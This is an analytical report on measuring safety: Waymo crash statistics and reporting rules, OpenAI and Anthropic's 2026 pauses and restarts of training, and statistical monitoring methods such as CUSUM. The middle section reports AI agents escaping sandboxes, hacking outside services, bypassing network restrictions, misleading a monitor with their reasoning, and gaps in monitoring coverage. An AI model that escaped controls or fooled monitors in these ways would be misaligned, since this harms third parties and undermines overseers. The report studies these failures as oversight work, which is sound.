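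In November 2026, NHTSA replaced its school-bus investigation with a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix. The query will assess the fix and look for the causes of the later incidents, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential.

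The figures show that the fix did not end the problem, but it may still have reduced it, because the period after the fix may have been much longer than the period before it, with more miles driven. Waymo's safety chief told a local station that its cars safely handle "thousands" of school bus encounters every week. If Waymo published the exact number for each month, outsiders could combine it with NHTSA's count to calculate a rate and track it over time.

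Waymo replied to the new query that it had received no citations since March 2026. At Austin's earlier pace of about one a week, the 20 or so weeks of school since then would have produced about 20 citations, so a true zero would be strong evidence of improvement. That evidence would be much weaker if Waymo now avoids those streets or if fewer buses carry cameras. A district without cameras may also issue no citations, no matter how many buses the cars pass.

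### Crashes that companies no longer have to report

Since 2021, companies have had to report crashes to NHTSA under its Standing General Order. NHTSA amended the order for the third time in 2025, with effect from 16 June. The main changes were:

| | Earlier rule | Rule since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Driver-assistance systems such as Autopilot: the car needs towing, but there is no serious injury, airbag deployment or collision with a pedestrian or cyclist | Report | No report |
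| Driverless systems: nobody is hurt and the damage is $1,000 or less | Report | No report |
| First report of a serious crash | Within one day | Within five days |

The order still covers the crashes that matter most. When a Waymo vehicle struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed its required report five days later (NHTSA, 2026).

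NHTSA made the change to reduce paperwork and concentrate on serious crashes. That may well be justified, since investigators learn little from a scraped bumper. But part of the fall in reported crashes after June 2025 is due to the new rule.

Suppose a driverless fleet has 100 crashes a month for two years, and 40 of them each month cause less than $1,000 of damage. After the first year, the company stops reporting those 40. The reported monthly count drops to 60, and a trend line through all 24 months falls by 32% a year, although the cars are crashing as often as before. With so little noise in the data, the false trend would also be statistically significant.

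To compare crash counts from before and after the rule change, an analyst can count only the crashes that companies would have reported under both rules. This is straightforward for airbag deployments, which have stayed reportable. It is harder for minor damage, because many old reports don't include a repair cost. Companies now estimate that cost themselves, so a small change in how they estimate it could move many crashes across the $1,000 threshold. Inflation will also slowly raise the count by making the same damage more expensive to repair.

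The change could also affect the Autopilot query, whose 20 crashes came mainly from reports under this order. Since June 2025, Tesla has not had to report a crash under the order if the only criterion it met was that a vehicle was towed, which may be the case when a Tesla slides off a wet road. The slippery-road group could therefore shrink even if the update had no effect. NHTSA can avoid this problem by demanding the missing records from Tesla as part of the query.

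Companies testing automated cars in California have also filed yearly reports of *disengagements*, occasions when the technology fails or a test driver has to take over for safety. In April 2025, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed replacing these with reports on system failures and on events such as hard braking and cars becoming immobilized in traffic.

There was a good case for dropping disengagements as a measure of safety. A cautious test driver takes over more often than a careless one, and a company can improve its figures by testing on easier roads. The reports also cover only testing, so a company's cars drop out of them when they move to commercial service. The new measures should be more informative, but no one can join them to the old series. Requiring companies to file both kinds of report for a year would show how the old and new measures relate.

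### Why minor crashes settle before deaths

Waymo publishes comparisons of its crash rates with those of human drivers. In December 2025, it told CBS News that its cars had one fifth as many injury crashes as human drivers and one twelfth as many injury crashes involving pedestrians.

These comparisons are less certain for more serious outcomes. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, found 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same driverless mileage (95% confidence interval 39% to 99%). One would expect an interval that wide when comparing about two crashes with 13 for human drivers.

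Injury crashes of all kinds are far more common, so the same miles give a narrower interval. If Waymo's cars had 45 such crashes where human drivers would have had 225, the reduction would be 80%, with an interval of about 73% to 85%. Deaths are much rarer. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about 0.6 deaths over 56.7 million miles, so an equally dangerous fleet would have had no deaths more than half the time.

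*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND, 2016) calculates how far a fleet of automated cars must drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. The US rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If automated cars had the same rate, the chance of no deaths in *N* miles would be about e^(−0.0000000109 × *N*). This falls to 5% when *N* is about 275 million, which is the 3/*n* rule for zero observed cases applied to miles.

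The same calculation with RAND's rates for less serious events gives much smaller numbers:

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without one needed | Time at 2 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 6 days |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 2 weeks |
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 2.6 years |

Any large fleet will have a crash before long, so analysts compare crash and injury rates instead of waiting for a period with no crashes or injuries. The table shows why weeks or months of driving are enough to compare these rates, but not death rates.

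### How far the fleets have come

Waymo passed 100 million driverless miles in July 2025. It had driven 170 million by the time of the construction-zone recall in June 2026, according to Curry's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. At two million miles a week, driving the remaining 105 million to reach 275 million would take about a year.

If nobody had died in those 170 million miles, the upper limit on the death rate would be 1.76 per 100 million miles, 62% above RAND's figure for human drivers. A fleet no safer than human drivers would drive that far without a death about 16% of the time. The death rate for human drivers has hardly changed since RAND's calculation. NHTSA's estimate for the first nine months of 2025 was 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, which lowers the target to about 272 million miles.

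But the record is not free of deaths if it includes every crash involving a Waymo. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. The Waymo was not at fault, but the national rate counts deaths regardless of fault, so leaving this one out would bias the comparison in Waymo's favour. With one death, the fleet needs about 435 million miles to show the same thing, and with two it needs about 578 million.

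The national rate isn't an ideal benchmark either. It includes fast rural roads, where the death rate per mile is higher than in the cities Waymo serves, so it is too easy for Waymo to beat. On the other hand, it counts a death in a two-car crash once, while the same death would appear in each car's record, which makes the comparison too harsh on Waymo. A fair benchmark would use human drivers' crashes on similar roads and count each crash once for every vehicle involved.

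Reaching 275 million miles would also establish only an upper limit on the death rate. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a death rate of this size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, which is about 85 years of driving at Waymo's 2025 pace. A regulator therefore cannot tell from deaths alone, within a useful time, whether the risk from one company's cars has risen or fallen by a fifth.

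### What a software change does to old miles

RAND's calculation treats the fleet as one driver whose ability stays the same, but Waymo keeps changing its software. In November 2024 it replaced the version that hit barriers, and a year later it finished installing the school-bus fix. If every important update reset the mileage count, Waymo would have to drive two million miles a week for more than two and a half years without another such update.

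Resetting the mileage count at each software update would be too strict, because most of what the software does carries over from one version to the next, but pooling miles across versions without checking is too lenient. Suppose the old software had a true rate of 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles over 150 million miles, and a faulty update then raised the rate to 2.5 for the next 20 million. The expected rate over all 170 million miles would be 0.74, well below the human rate, even though the updated cars were more than twice as deadly as human drivers. There would also be a 61% chance that nobody had yet died on the new version.

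A regulator could allow a company to pool its miles across software versions if each new version first passes a test on events more frequent than deaths, such as injury crashes. If the old software had 0.8 injury crashes per million miles, the new version would need to drive about 12.5 million miles, or about six weeks of driving, for a better than 80% chance of detecting a doubling in that rate. Detecting a doubling in the death rate the same way would take nearly nine years.

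Tracking the injury rate can reveal a rise in deaths only if updates that cause more deaths also cause more injuries. That is plausible when an update makes the car drive worse in general, but not for every fault. A car that mishandles a rare situation at freeway speed could kill someone without noticeably changing the injury rate. Waymo's move onto freeways changed the risk as a software update might, because millions of safe miles on city streets are weak evidence about crashes at 65 miles an hour. Waymo would have to count its freeway miles separately, starting from the day it first carried passengers there.

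## How OpenAI and Anthropic decided to resume paused work in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had some training and testing on hold because their models had broken into other organisations' computers. Within weeks, both added new controls and restarted most of the work. They had much less evidence to go on than Waymo, which quickly gathers evidence about new software because its cars drive about two million miles a week.

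Deciding to restart paused work is different from claiming that a risk is stable, because a developer that has changed its system has no monitoring record of the new version. The existing record covers the old version, and the developer has to decide before it can collect a new one. The case for restarting therefore rests on tests of the new controls.

### OpenAI's first pause

In July, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test got out of their controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services that Fortune (2026) did not name. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then decided which workloads could resume, one at a time. Some restarted under new controls, while others needed changes first.

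OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, disclosed a two-week pause in *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. The pause applied to the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold, while smaller runs continued so that staff could study the models' behaviour and test the safeguards.

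OpenAI was also cautious because it had determined on 7 August that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. Work involving Astra needed the strictest security, and many workloads were still waiting for that security on 18 August. OpenAI moved safety research to the new environments first.

Deciding workload by workload limits the damage from a wrong decision. But OpenAI published neither a list of the workloads nor the results of its checks. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a workload resumed because its controls had passed a test or only because someone had installed them. While making these decisions, OpenAI was also rewriting its framework, which contains its main safety rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

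### The new monitoring standard

OpenAI had mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. The new standard covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and any use of Astra with tools. Detectors continuously check a model's internal activity and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which need more computing power than the detectors.

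OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system detects concerning activity. If a model has probably violated a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, although the percentage varies widely between workloads. At that rate, if running the models in a project costs $10 million, monitoring them would add about $2 million.

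The 30-minute limits, among the few numbers OpenAI gave, cover how fast staff hear of a problem and respond to it. They do not set the share of dangerous actions that the monitors must catch, so a system that missed half of all escapes could still meet both limits.

OpenAI later tested the expanded system by replaying the recorded activity from July. It raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Even if staff had taken several hours to respond, they would have had time to prevent the breach.

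The replay is good evidence that the new system would have caught that incident. It is weaker evidence about other incidents, because OpenAI expanded the monitoring already knowing what had happened in July. A recording also can't show how agents would behave if they noticed the monitors.

### The restart on 28 August

On 26 August, OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It restarted the large run two days later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company had put new safety and security requirements in place before the restart, but gives no numerical criterion that the run had to meet.

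In the same announcement, OpenAI reported results from simulated tasks it had built, in which a model could attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving its assigned problem. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

Such a large gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Even with only ten tests per model, six attempts against none would give a p-value of about 0.01. It is harder to know how rare the behaviour is in Astra, because the announcement does not give the number of tests. By the 3/*n* rule, 300 tests without an attempt would still be consistent with a rate of up to 1%, or 100 attempts in 10,000 tasks.

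The results also describe Astra, but the restarted run was meant to produce a future version of it. Reinforcement learning changes how a model behaves, so a model can behave well at the start of a run and much worse by the end.

An experiment in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) shows how much training can change a model's behavior. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. Afterward, the model tended to break out of its simulated environment and attack simulated outside systems. It had not misbehaved to the same degree before this training.

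OpenAI could deal with this by repeating its tests at fixed points in a run and stopping the run if attempts rose above a stated rate. It said it now requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, but did not say how strong that evidence has to be.

### The incident of 20 September and the wider pause

On 20 September, 23 days after the restart, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got around its network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI had a safety case for its training, a kind of argument that comes from safety-critical industries (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). The safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded, according to an OpenAI report quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent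 bypasses internet curbs*.

The first assumption was wrong, but the second held in this case. The monitoring system flagged the access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the run did not stop automatically as expected, which caused confusion about whether it should have. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the alert had the highest priority, the August standard called for a pause within 30 minutes.

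OpenAI then found other cases in which agents had reached outside services. The monitoring system had not rated all of them as severely as expected, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. A chart of severe alerts would therefore have made the weeks before 20 September look safer than they were.

This time OpenAI paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It also decided not to train the affected model further, even though the training had correctly penalised the behaviour. It would resume only after confirming that the gap was closed and carrying out more red-teaming. A test could show that the gap was still open, but the red-teaming only had to take place, whatever it found.

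OpenAI resumed training and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. It described the evidence on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Teams of its strongest models had tried to break out of the research environment, and some had reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

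OpenAI concluded that it had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Routes that take more effort could still exist, as could routes that the monitors would notice. Accepting routes that the monitors would notice is reasonable only if staff stop a run quickly after an alert, which they had failed to do on 20 September.

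The red team's discovery of serious flaws serves the same purpose as a positive control in a measurement. It shows that the team could find such flaws, but not how many remain. Two teams can estimate the total by searching separately and comparing their lists. If each finds ten flaws and eight are the same, the estimated total is 10 × 10 / 8, or about 12, and the teams have probably found nearly all of them. If only two are the same, the estimate is 50, of which they have found 18. The method underestimates the total when both teams tend to find the same easy flaws, as copies of one AI model probably would.

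OpenAI also added two independent controls, either of which would have prevented the September access. If each fails once in 100 attempts and the failures are unrelated, both fail once in 10,000 attempts. But if one in ten failures of the first control has a cause that also disables the second, both fail about once in 1,000. Measuring the benefit of the second control therefore requires testing the two together.

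The most cautious change was to train frontier models without live internet access, using stored web pages instead. This removes a source of danger that monitoring could only detect. OpenAI plans to keep the restriction until better safeguards justify wider access, but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* noted that the company did not describe those safeguards.

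### What Anthropic restarted and what it kept on hold

Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations of its pre-release models on 23 July. A week later it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during such tests. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, which is standard in these evaluations, and an outside partner's test environment had been open to the internet by mistake.

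Anthropic also briefly stopped its own cyber evaluations. For several weeks it kept pre-release models out of its higher-risk training environments, which are the simulated settings and tasks used in reinforcement learning. By 31 August, most of this work had resumed:

| Work | Status on 31 August | What Anthropic required |
|---|---|---|
| Internal cyber evaluations | Resumed | A monitor that blocks escape attempts as they happen, and stronger isolation for high-risk tests |
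| External cyber evaluations | Resumed | Partners verify the isolation before each evaluation, tell the model what is off limits and monitor it live |
| Most reinforcement learning | Resumed | A similar monitor in the higher-risk environments |
| Some high-risk training environments | On hold | Manual review |
| Other high-risk training environments | On hold | An updated version of the monitor |

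Anthropic was more specific than OpenAI about what was still on hold and why, but neither company gave a numerical criterion. Anthropic did not specify what a reviewer has to find in a "manual review", and it published no minimum detection rate for the monitor.

Anthropic also resumed before it had finished investigating. It blamed the incidents partly on poor operational security and partly on the models, which had played down evidence that they were on the real internet and had been willing to do harm to complete a task. The new controls mainly addressed operational security. Anthropic argues that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. That is a good reason to resume once the isolation is reliable, but Anthropic had wrongly relied on that isolation before.

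Anthropic published a fuller assessment in September. In a simulation of the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while two newer models did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic reported that its new blocking monitors reliably catch such behaviour. A separate monitor that reviews records afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning misled it.

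At a rate of 30%, 1,000 such runs would include about 300 harmful attempts, and a monitor that blocked 99% of them would let three through. The real rate may be much lower, since Anthropic designed the scenario to provoke this behaviour, and the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. But because models can recognise a simulation, one that behaves well there might behave differently on a real network.

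Anthropic had used a more definite rule in April, when it froze changes to its main training environments for about a month because it was finding more faults than it could fix. It flagged over 10% of the environments, and each had to be fixed and given a new certificate before it could return to training. Even so, some faulty environments stayed in use because reviewers had wrongly dismissed warnings about them as false alarms.

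### Why a few quiet weeks are weak evidence

Time without incidents during a pause is not evidence that the paused work is safe, because the work isn't running. Only time after the restart counts, and serious incidents are so rare that a few weeks without one would be unsurprising even if the new controls did nothing.

Suppose a company's training used to cause one serious incident every 60 days on average. If nothing had improved, the company would still have a 68% chance of getting through the 23 days from 28 August to 20 September without an incident. If new controls had halved the rate, the chance would be 83%, only about 1.2 times as high. The company would need about 180 days without an incident to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen below one every 60 days.

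Calendar days are also a poor measure of exposure. The opportunities for an incident each day increase with the number and size of a company's runs, which may be different after a pause. Counting the tasks that models attempt with access to tools would allow a fairer comparison with the period before it.

A period can also seem quiet because nobody has found the incident yet. An OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian health services portal on 18 June, and the company did not discover this until 11 August. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident of its own, from January. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed a set of tests that also had internet access.

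Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found all four known incidents again, but no others as serious. A search that detects only half of such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time, so the result is moderately reassuring. But Anthropic already knew about the four when it designed the search, which may have made them easier to find than an unfamiliar kind of incident.

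### Reasons to resume and the proposal for safety cases

A company cannot wait for 180 quiet days while the work is paused, and a longer pause harms safety as well as business. OpenAI used smaller training runs to check whether its safeguards worked. Anthropic uses cyber evaluations to learn how dangerous its models are, and it values outside partners because they offer more varied tests and an independent assessment. Halting those tests removed a source of danger but also made it harder to learn about that danger.

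These are good reasons to restart safety research and small tests first, as OpenAI did, but weaker reasons to restart the largest run, which also makes the next model more capable. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused great cost and delay to its research, so it had a strong incentive to judge those standards sufficient. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic wants a way for the whole industry to slow down together. This would reduce the competitive disadvantage of a longer pause.

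On 28 September, during its second pause, OpenAI proposed a stricter procedure in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents. Ideally the documentation would amount to a full safety case, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" because the new abilities that emerge as models improve make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

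A safety case suits a restart because it does not need a long series of data. The developer states the assumptions that must hold for the work to be safe and gives evidence for each. When something goes wrong, the developer can also identify which assumption failed, as OpenAI did in September. That incident also shows that a stated assumption can be false, so a useful case would specify how the developer tested each one, how often the test would miss a real fault, and which result would stop the run.

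Having someone outside the company check the evidence would also help. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety non-profits, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. According to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*, they found several vulnerabilities and estimated that only about 75% to 94% of the internal agent traffic from OpenAI's more powerful models was eligible for monitoring. Problems in the remaining traffic, up to about a quarter of the total, could not have triggered an alert.

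The review covered the system as it was on or before 21 July, so it does not show whether the expanded version was good enough for either restart. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI also had the right to redact sensitive details from the public summary, and the reviewers could not independently disclose what it removed, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

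Anthropic agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an investigation of its four incidents, initially for eight weeks. It announced this after most of the paused work had resumed, so the findings would come too late to inform the decision to resume, though they could still lead Anthropic to reverse it. By November, OpenAI was continuously red-teaming its research environment and had added safety cases to its process.

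## Watching for a risk's return after monitoring is reduced

OpenAI and Anthropic expanded their monitoring when they restarted paused work, but a developer whose measured risk has passed a non-inferiority test can move to *reduced monitoring*, measuring less often or on a smaller sample. The measurements then only have to reveal a rise in risk soon enough for someone to act. The main drawback of checking less is a longer *detection delay*, the time between a real rise and the alarm that reports it.

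### What to keep measuring and what restarts full monitoring

The developer should keep tracking the same measure it used to support its stability claim, defined and graded the same way, because a new measure has no baseline. A random sample of all conversations keeps the overall rate comparable with earlier results, but it can hide a rise in one group. If the rate of harm doubles in a group that makes up 5% of users and previously had an average rate, the overall rate rises by only 5%.

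In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) simulated a decline in answer quality confined to one topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the decline, even when it sent 30% of the items to its better grader, but one that tracked each topic separately detected it with the same budget. A developer with little money for checking should therefore draw extra conversations from the groups it worries about most, such as teenagers, and correct for the oversampling when it calculates the overall rate.

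It should also keep its complaint channels open, which takes few resources. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

A *restart trigger* is a condition, written down in advance, that brings back full monitoring or a safeguard. Without one, staff have to argue for the extra expense just when the evidence is unclear. A chatbot company might write these:

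| Trigger | Written condition | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Any change to the model behind the product, including further training | The full sample |
| New tools | The model gains web access, long-term memory or control of other software | The full sample and tests of what the model can now do |
| New users | A group that the old data hardly covered passes 5% of use | The full sample for that group |
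| Incident | One confirmed case of severe harm, or a near miss | An investigation and the full sample |
| Alarm | The monthly count reaches a fixed limit | A check of the data within a week, then the full sample |

Once full monitoring resumes, it should last until the risk passes the original test again, against the original baseline. If every model update restarts full monitoring, a company that updates its model every two months would hardly ever return to reduced monitoring. It could exempt an update that does no worse than the old model on a large fixed set of prompts, but if it exempts every update because each one is small, updates will never restart full monitoring.

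A trigger based on incidents also needs a carefully chosen definition of "incident". According to Sidhu and colleagues, the EU AI Act's "serious incident" mainly covers harm that has already happened, while California's "critical safety incident" also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. A trigger that used the EU definition would fail to catch most near misses.

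### What a smaller sample costs

Suppose that harm occurs in 1 of every 1,000 conversations and the rate then doubles. A company that checks 20,000 conversations a month expects about 20 cases before the rise and 40 after it. If it sets the alarm at 32 cases, it will catch the rise within a month about nine times in ten. If it checks only 2,000 conversations a month, it expects two cases before the rise and four after, and has to set the alarm at seven to keep false alarms below 1% a month. That alarm has only about an 11% chance of catching the doubling each month, so the average wait is about nine months, and the chance of a whole year passing without an alarm is one in four.

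The table adds two intermediate sample sizes. Each of the four alarms has a false-alarm rate below 1% a month. The last column assumes the chatbot has 10 million conversations a month.

| Checked a month | Expected cases, before and after | Alarm at | Chance of an alarm each month | Average delay | Extra harmful conversations by the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 20 and 40 | 32 | 91% | 1.1 months | 11,000 |
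| 10,000 | 10 and 20 | 19 | 62% | 1.6 months | 16,000 |
| 5,000 | 5 and 10 | 12 | 30% | 3.3 months | 33,000 |
| 2,000 | 2 and 4 | 7 | 11% | 9.0 months | 90,000 |

The first part of the cut allows far less harm per dollar saved than the rest. If each check costs $1 and the company expects one such doubling every five years, going from 20,000 to 10,000 checks a month saves $600,000 over that time and allows about 5,000 more harmful conversations, or about $115 saved for each one. Going from 10,000 to 2,000 saves another $480,000 but allows about 74,000 more, or about $6.50 for each. A company might accept the first reduction if the harm is rude answers, but it would struggle to defend the second for almost any harm worth tracking.

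The company could instead spend the same money on one check of 20,000 conversations every ten months. It would then take about six months on average to detect a doubling, instead of nine. But if the rate rose tenfold, the monthly sample of 2,000 would almost certainly detect the rise within a month, while the next large check might be most of a year away. Small, frequent samples protect better against sudden large rises, and they can also detect small rises sooner if the company judges the months together.

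### Adding up small excesses

Five cases in a month, when two are normal, is not enough for an alarm at seven. Several such months in a row are much stronger evidence, but an alarm that starts afresh each month ignores that. The *cumulative sum chart*, or CUSUM, keeps a running score of the excess. Its formula for counts is

*C*ₜ = max(0, *C*ₜ₋₁ + *Y*ₜ − *k*),

where *C*ₜ is the score after month *t*, *Y*ₜ is the number of cases found that month, and *k* is an allowance subtracted every month. The score starts at zero and can't fall below it, so good months do not build up credit that would hide a later rise. The company raises the alarm when the score reaches a fixed limit.

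The standard allowance, as given in *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts*, is

*k* = (λ₁ − λ₀) / ln(λ₁ / λ₀),

where λ₀ is the normal monthly count and λ₁ is the count the company wants to detect. With two and four cases, *k* is 2 / ln 2, or about 2.9. Rounding it to 3 and setting the limit at 5 keeps the arithmetic simple. In this invented run, the rate doubles at the start of month 4:

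| Month | Cases found | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 + 2 − 3 = −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 + 4 − 3 = 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 3 = −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 + 5 − 3 = 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 + 3 − 3 = 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | 2 + 5 − 3 = 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 4 + 4 − 3 = 5 | 5 (alarm) |

No month reached seven cases, so the simple alarm would not have gone off. On average, this chart detects the doubling in about five months, while the simple alarm takes about nine with the same 2,000 conversations. The chart raises false alarms slightly more often, about once every 16 years instead of once every 18.

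Hospitals have used such charts to check that an improvement lasts. Southmead Hospital in Bristol cut its rate of low Apgar scores, a sign that a newborn is in poor condition, from 0.86% to 0.44% after it began regular emergency training. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* (Sibanda and Sibanda, 2007) then charted the hospital's 2005 births as if in real time, updating the chart after every birth instead of every month. For first-time mothers, each low score added about 0.40 to the total, each normal score subtracted about 0.003, and the chart raised an alarm when the total reached 1.

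The chart signalled twice for first-time mothers, at the 755th and 1,387th births, and twice for other mothers. The rate for the whole year was 0.67%, with 27 cases, ten more than expected. A real-time alarm could have led the hospital to look for the cause before some of those cases occurred.

Sibanda and Sibanda deliberately chose a low limit of 1. Raising it to 1.5 would have lengthened the average gap between false alarms for first-time mothers from 1,730 births to 4,420, but also the time to detect a 50% rise from 710 births to 1,300. They caution that an alarm does not prove that care got worse, and they say the first step after one is to check the data. Because the analysis was retrospective, nobody had acted on the second alarm for the other mothers, yet the rate then dropped to 0.24% for the rest of the year.

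Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, also recommend a CUSUM for surgical results, adjusted for how ill each patient was. They warn that adding up results over long periods can delay detection. For a chatbot, the equivalent adjustment would allow for changes in who uses it. A poor adjustment can do harm, though. Sibanda and Sibanda dropped theirs because it fitted badly, and analysed the two groups of mothers separately.

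A CUSUM is sensitive to errors in the assumed baseline rate. If the true baseline in the chatbot example were 1.25 cases per 1,000 instead of 1, false alarms would come about every 40 months instead of every 190. An error of that size is quite likely if the company estimates the baseline from a year of monthly samples of 2,000, which would contain only about 24 cases and leave an uncertainty of roughly 20% either way. Monthly samples of 20,000 would reduce the uncertainty to about 6%, so the company should estimate its baseline before it cuts the sample.

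### Why repeated testing needs a different guarantee

A company that runs an ordinary test at the 5% level on each month's data has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm within a year, even if nothing has changed. Staff who have investigated several false alarms may start to dismiss real ones.

Checking more often makes false alarms more likely. Li repeated a common industry method, an ordinary test on the most recent observations, whenever a new observation arrived. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of the simulated streams in which nothing changed, and in 67% on a second dataset.

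*Anytime-valid* methods limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, no matter how often someone checks the data. One such method imagines a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the null hypothesis that the harm rate is still 1 in 1,000 or lower. Each harmful conversation doubles the gambler's money, and each harmless one shrinks it by about 0.1%. The company can check the total after every conversation and raise the alarm if it reaches $20. If the null hypothesis is true, the gambler can't expect to profit, and by a theorem called *Ville's inequality*, the chance of the money ever reaching $20 is at most 5%.

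On the seven months in the CUSUM table, the gambler would finish with about $14, which is not yet enough for an alarm, though another month with four cases would bring the total to $30. The CUSUM is faster here because its guarantee is weaker. It will eventually raise a false alarm, while the gambler probably never will.

With the unrounded allowance, the CUSUM score changes each month by the same amount as the base-2 logarithm of the gambler's money, except that the score never goes below zero. The gambler can lose almost everything during a long quiet period. After a year with two cases every month, less than a tenth of a cent of the original $1 would be left. If the rate then doubled, the gambler would typically need more than nine months to get back to $1 and more than a year to reach $20. A company can avoid this delay by starting new bets at intervals, but each new bet uses up part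 of the 5% allowance for false alarms. For a risk that has been quiet for years, the CUSUM is usually the more practical choice.

### Combining a few human checks with many automated ones

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) applies anytime-valid methods to AI models already in use. Its monitor ignores changes in the data that do not make the model perform substantially worse. The monitor needs the correct answers for at least some cases, though they can arrive late. For a chatbot, getting these answers usually means paying people to read conversations.

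*Prediction-powered risk monitoring* gets more information from each human check. An AI grader assesses a large sample, people assess a small one, and the small sample corrects the grader's bias. Suppose the grader marks 3% of the large sample as harmful. In the small sample, it marks 3.5% and people mark 2.5%, so the grader's rate is one percentage point too high. Subtracting that point from 3% gives a corrected estimate of 2% for the large sample. A poor grader makes this estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

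*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proves an anytime-valid limit on false alarms for this method. The proof assumes that some correct labels arrive in every round, that the loss from each case lies between 0 and 1, and that cases within a round are independent draws. It assumes nothing about how the data change over time.

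They tested it on a language model answering exam-style questions, with one correct label and 15 unlabelled answers per round. At round 200 they began adding questions that were too hard for the model. Its average error rate passed the permitted limit at round 280, and the alarm came at about round 500. A monitor that used only the correct labels took until about round 530. The alarm came at about round 450 with the strongest AI grader they tried.

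The improvement is modest, and the alarm still came about 300 rounds after the change. Part of that delay occurs because the monitor tracks the average risk since it started, so a long good record slows it down. If a rate doubles after five stable years, the average will take another five years to rise by 50%. A company that uses this method should therefore restart the average whenever it accepts a new stability claim. The test also involved frequent errors, whereas one human label per round would seldom find a case of a harm that occurs once in 1,000 conversations.

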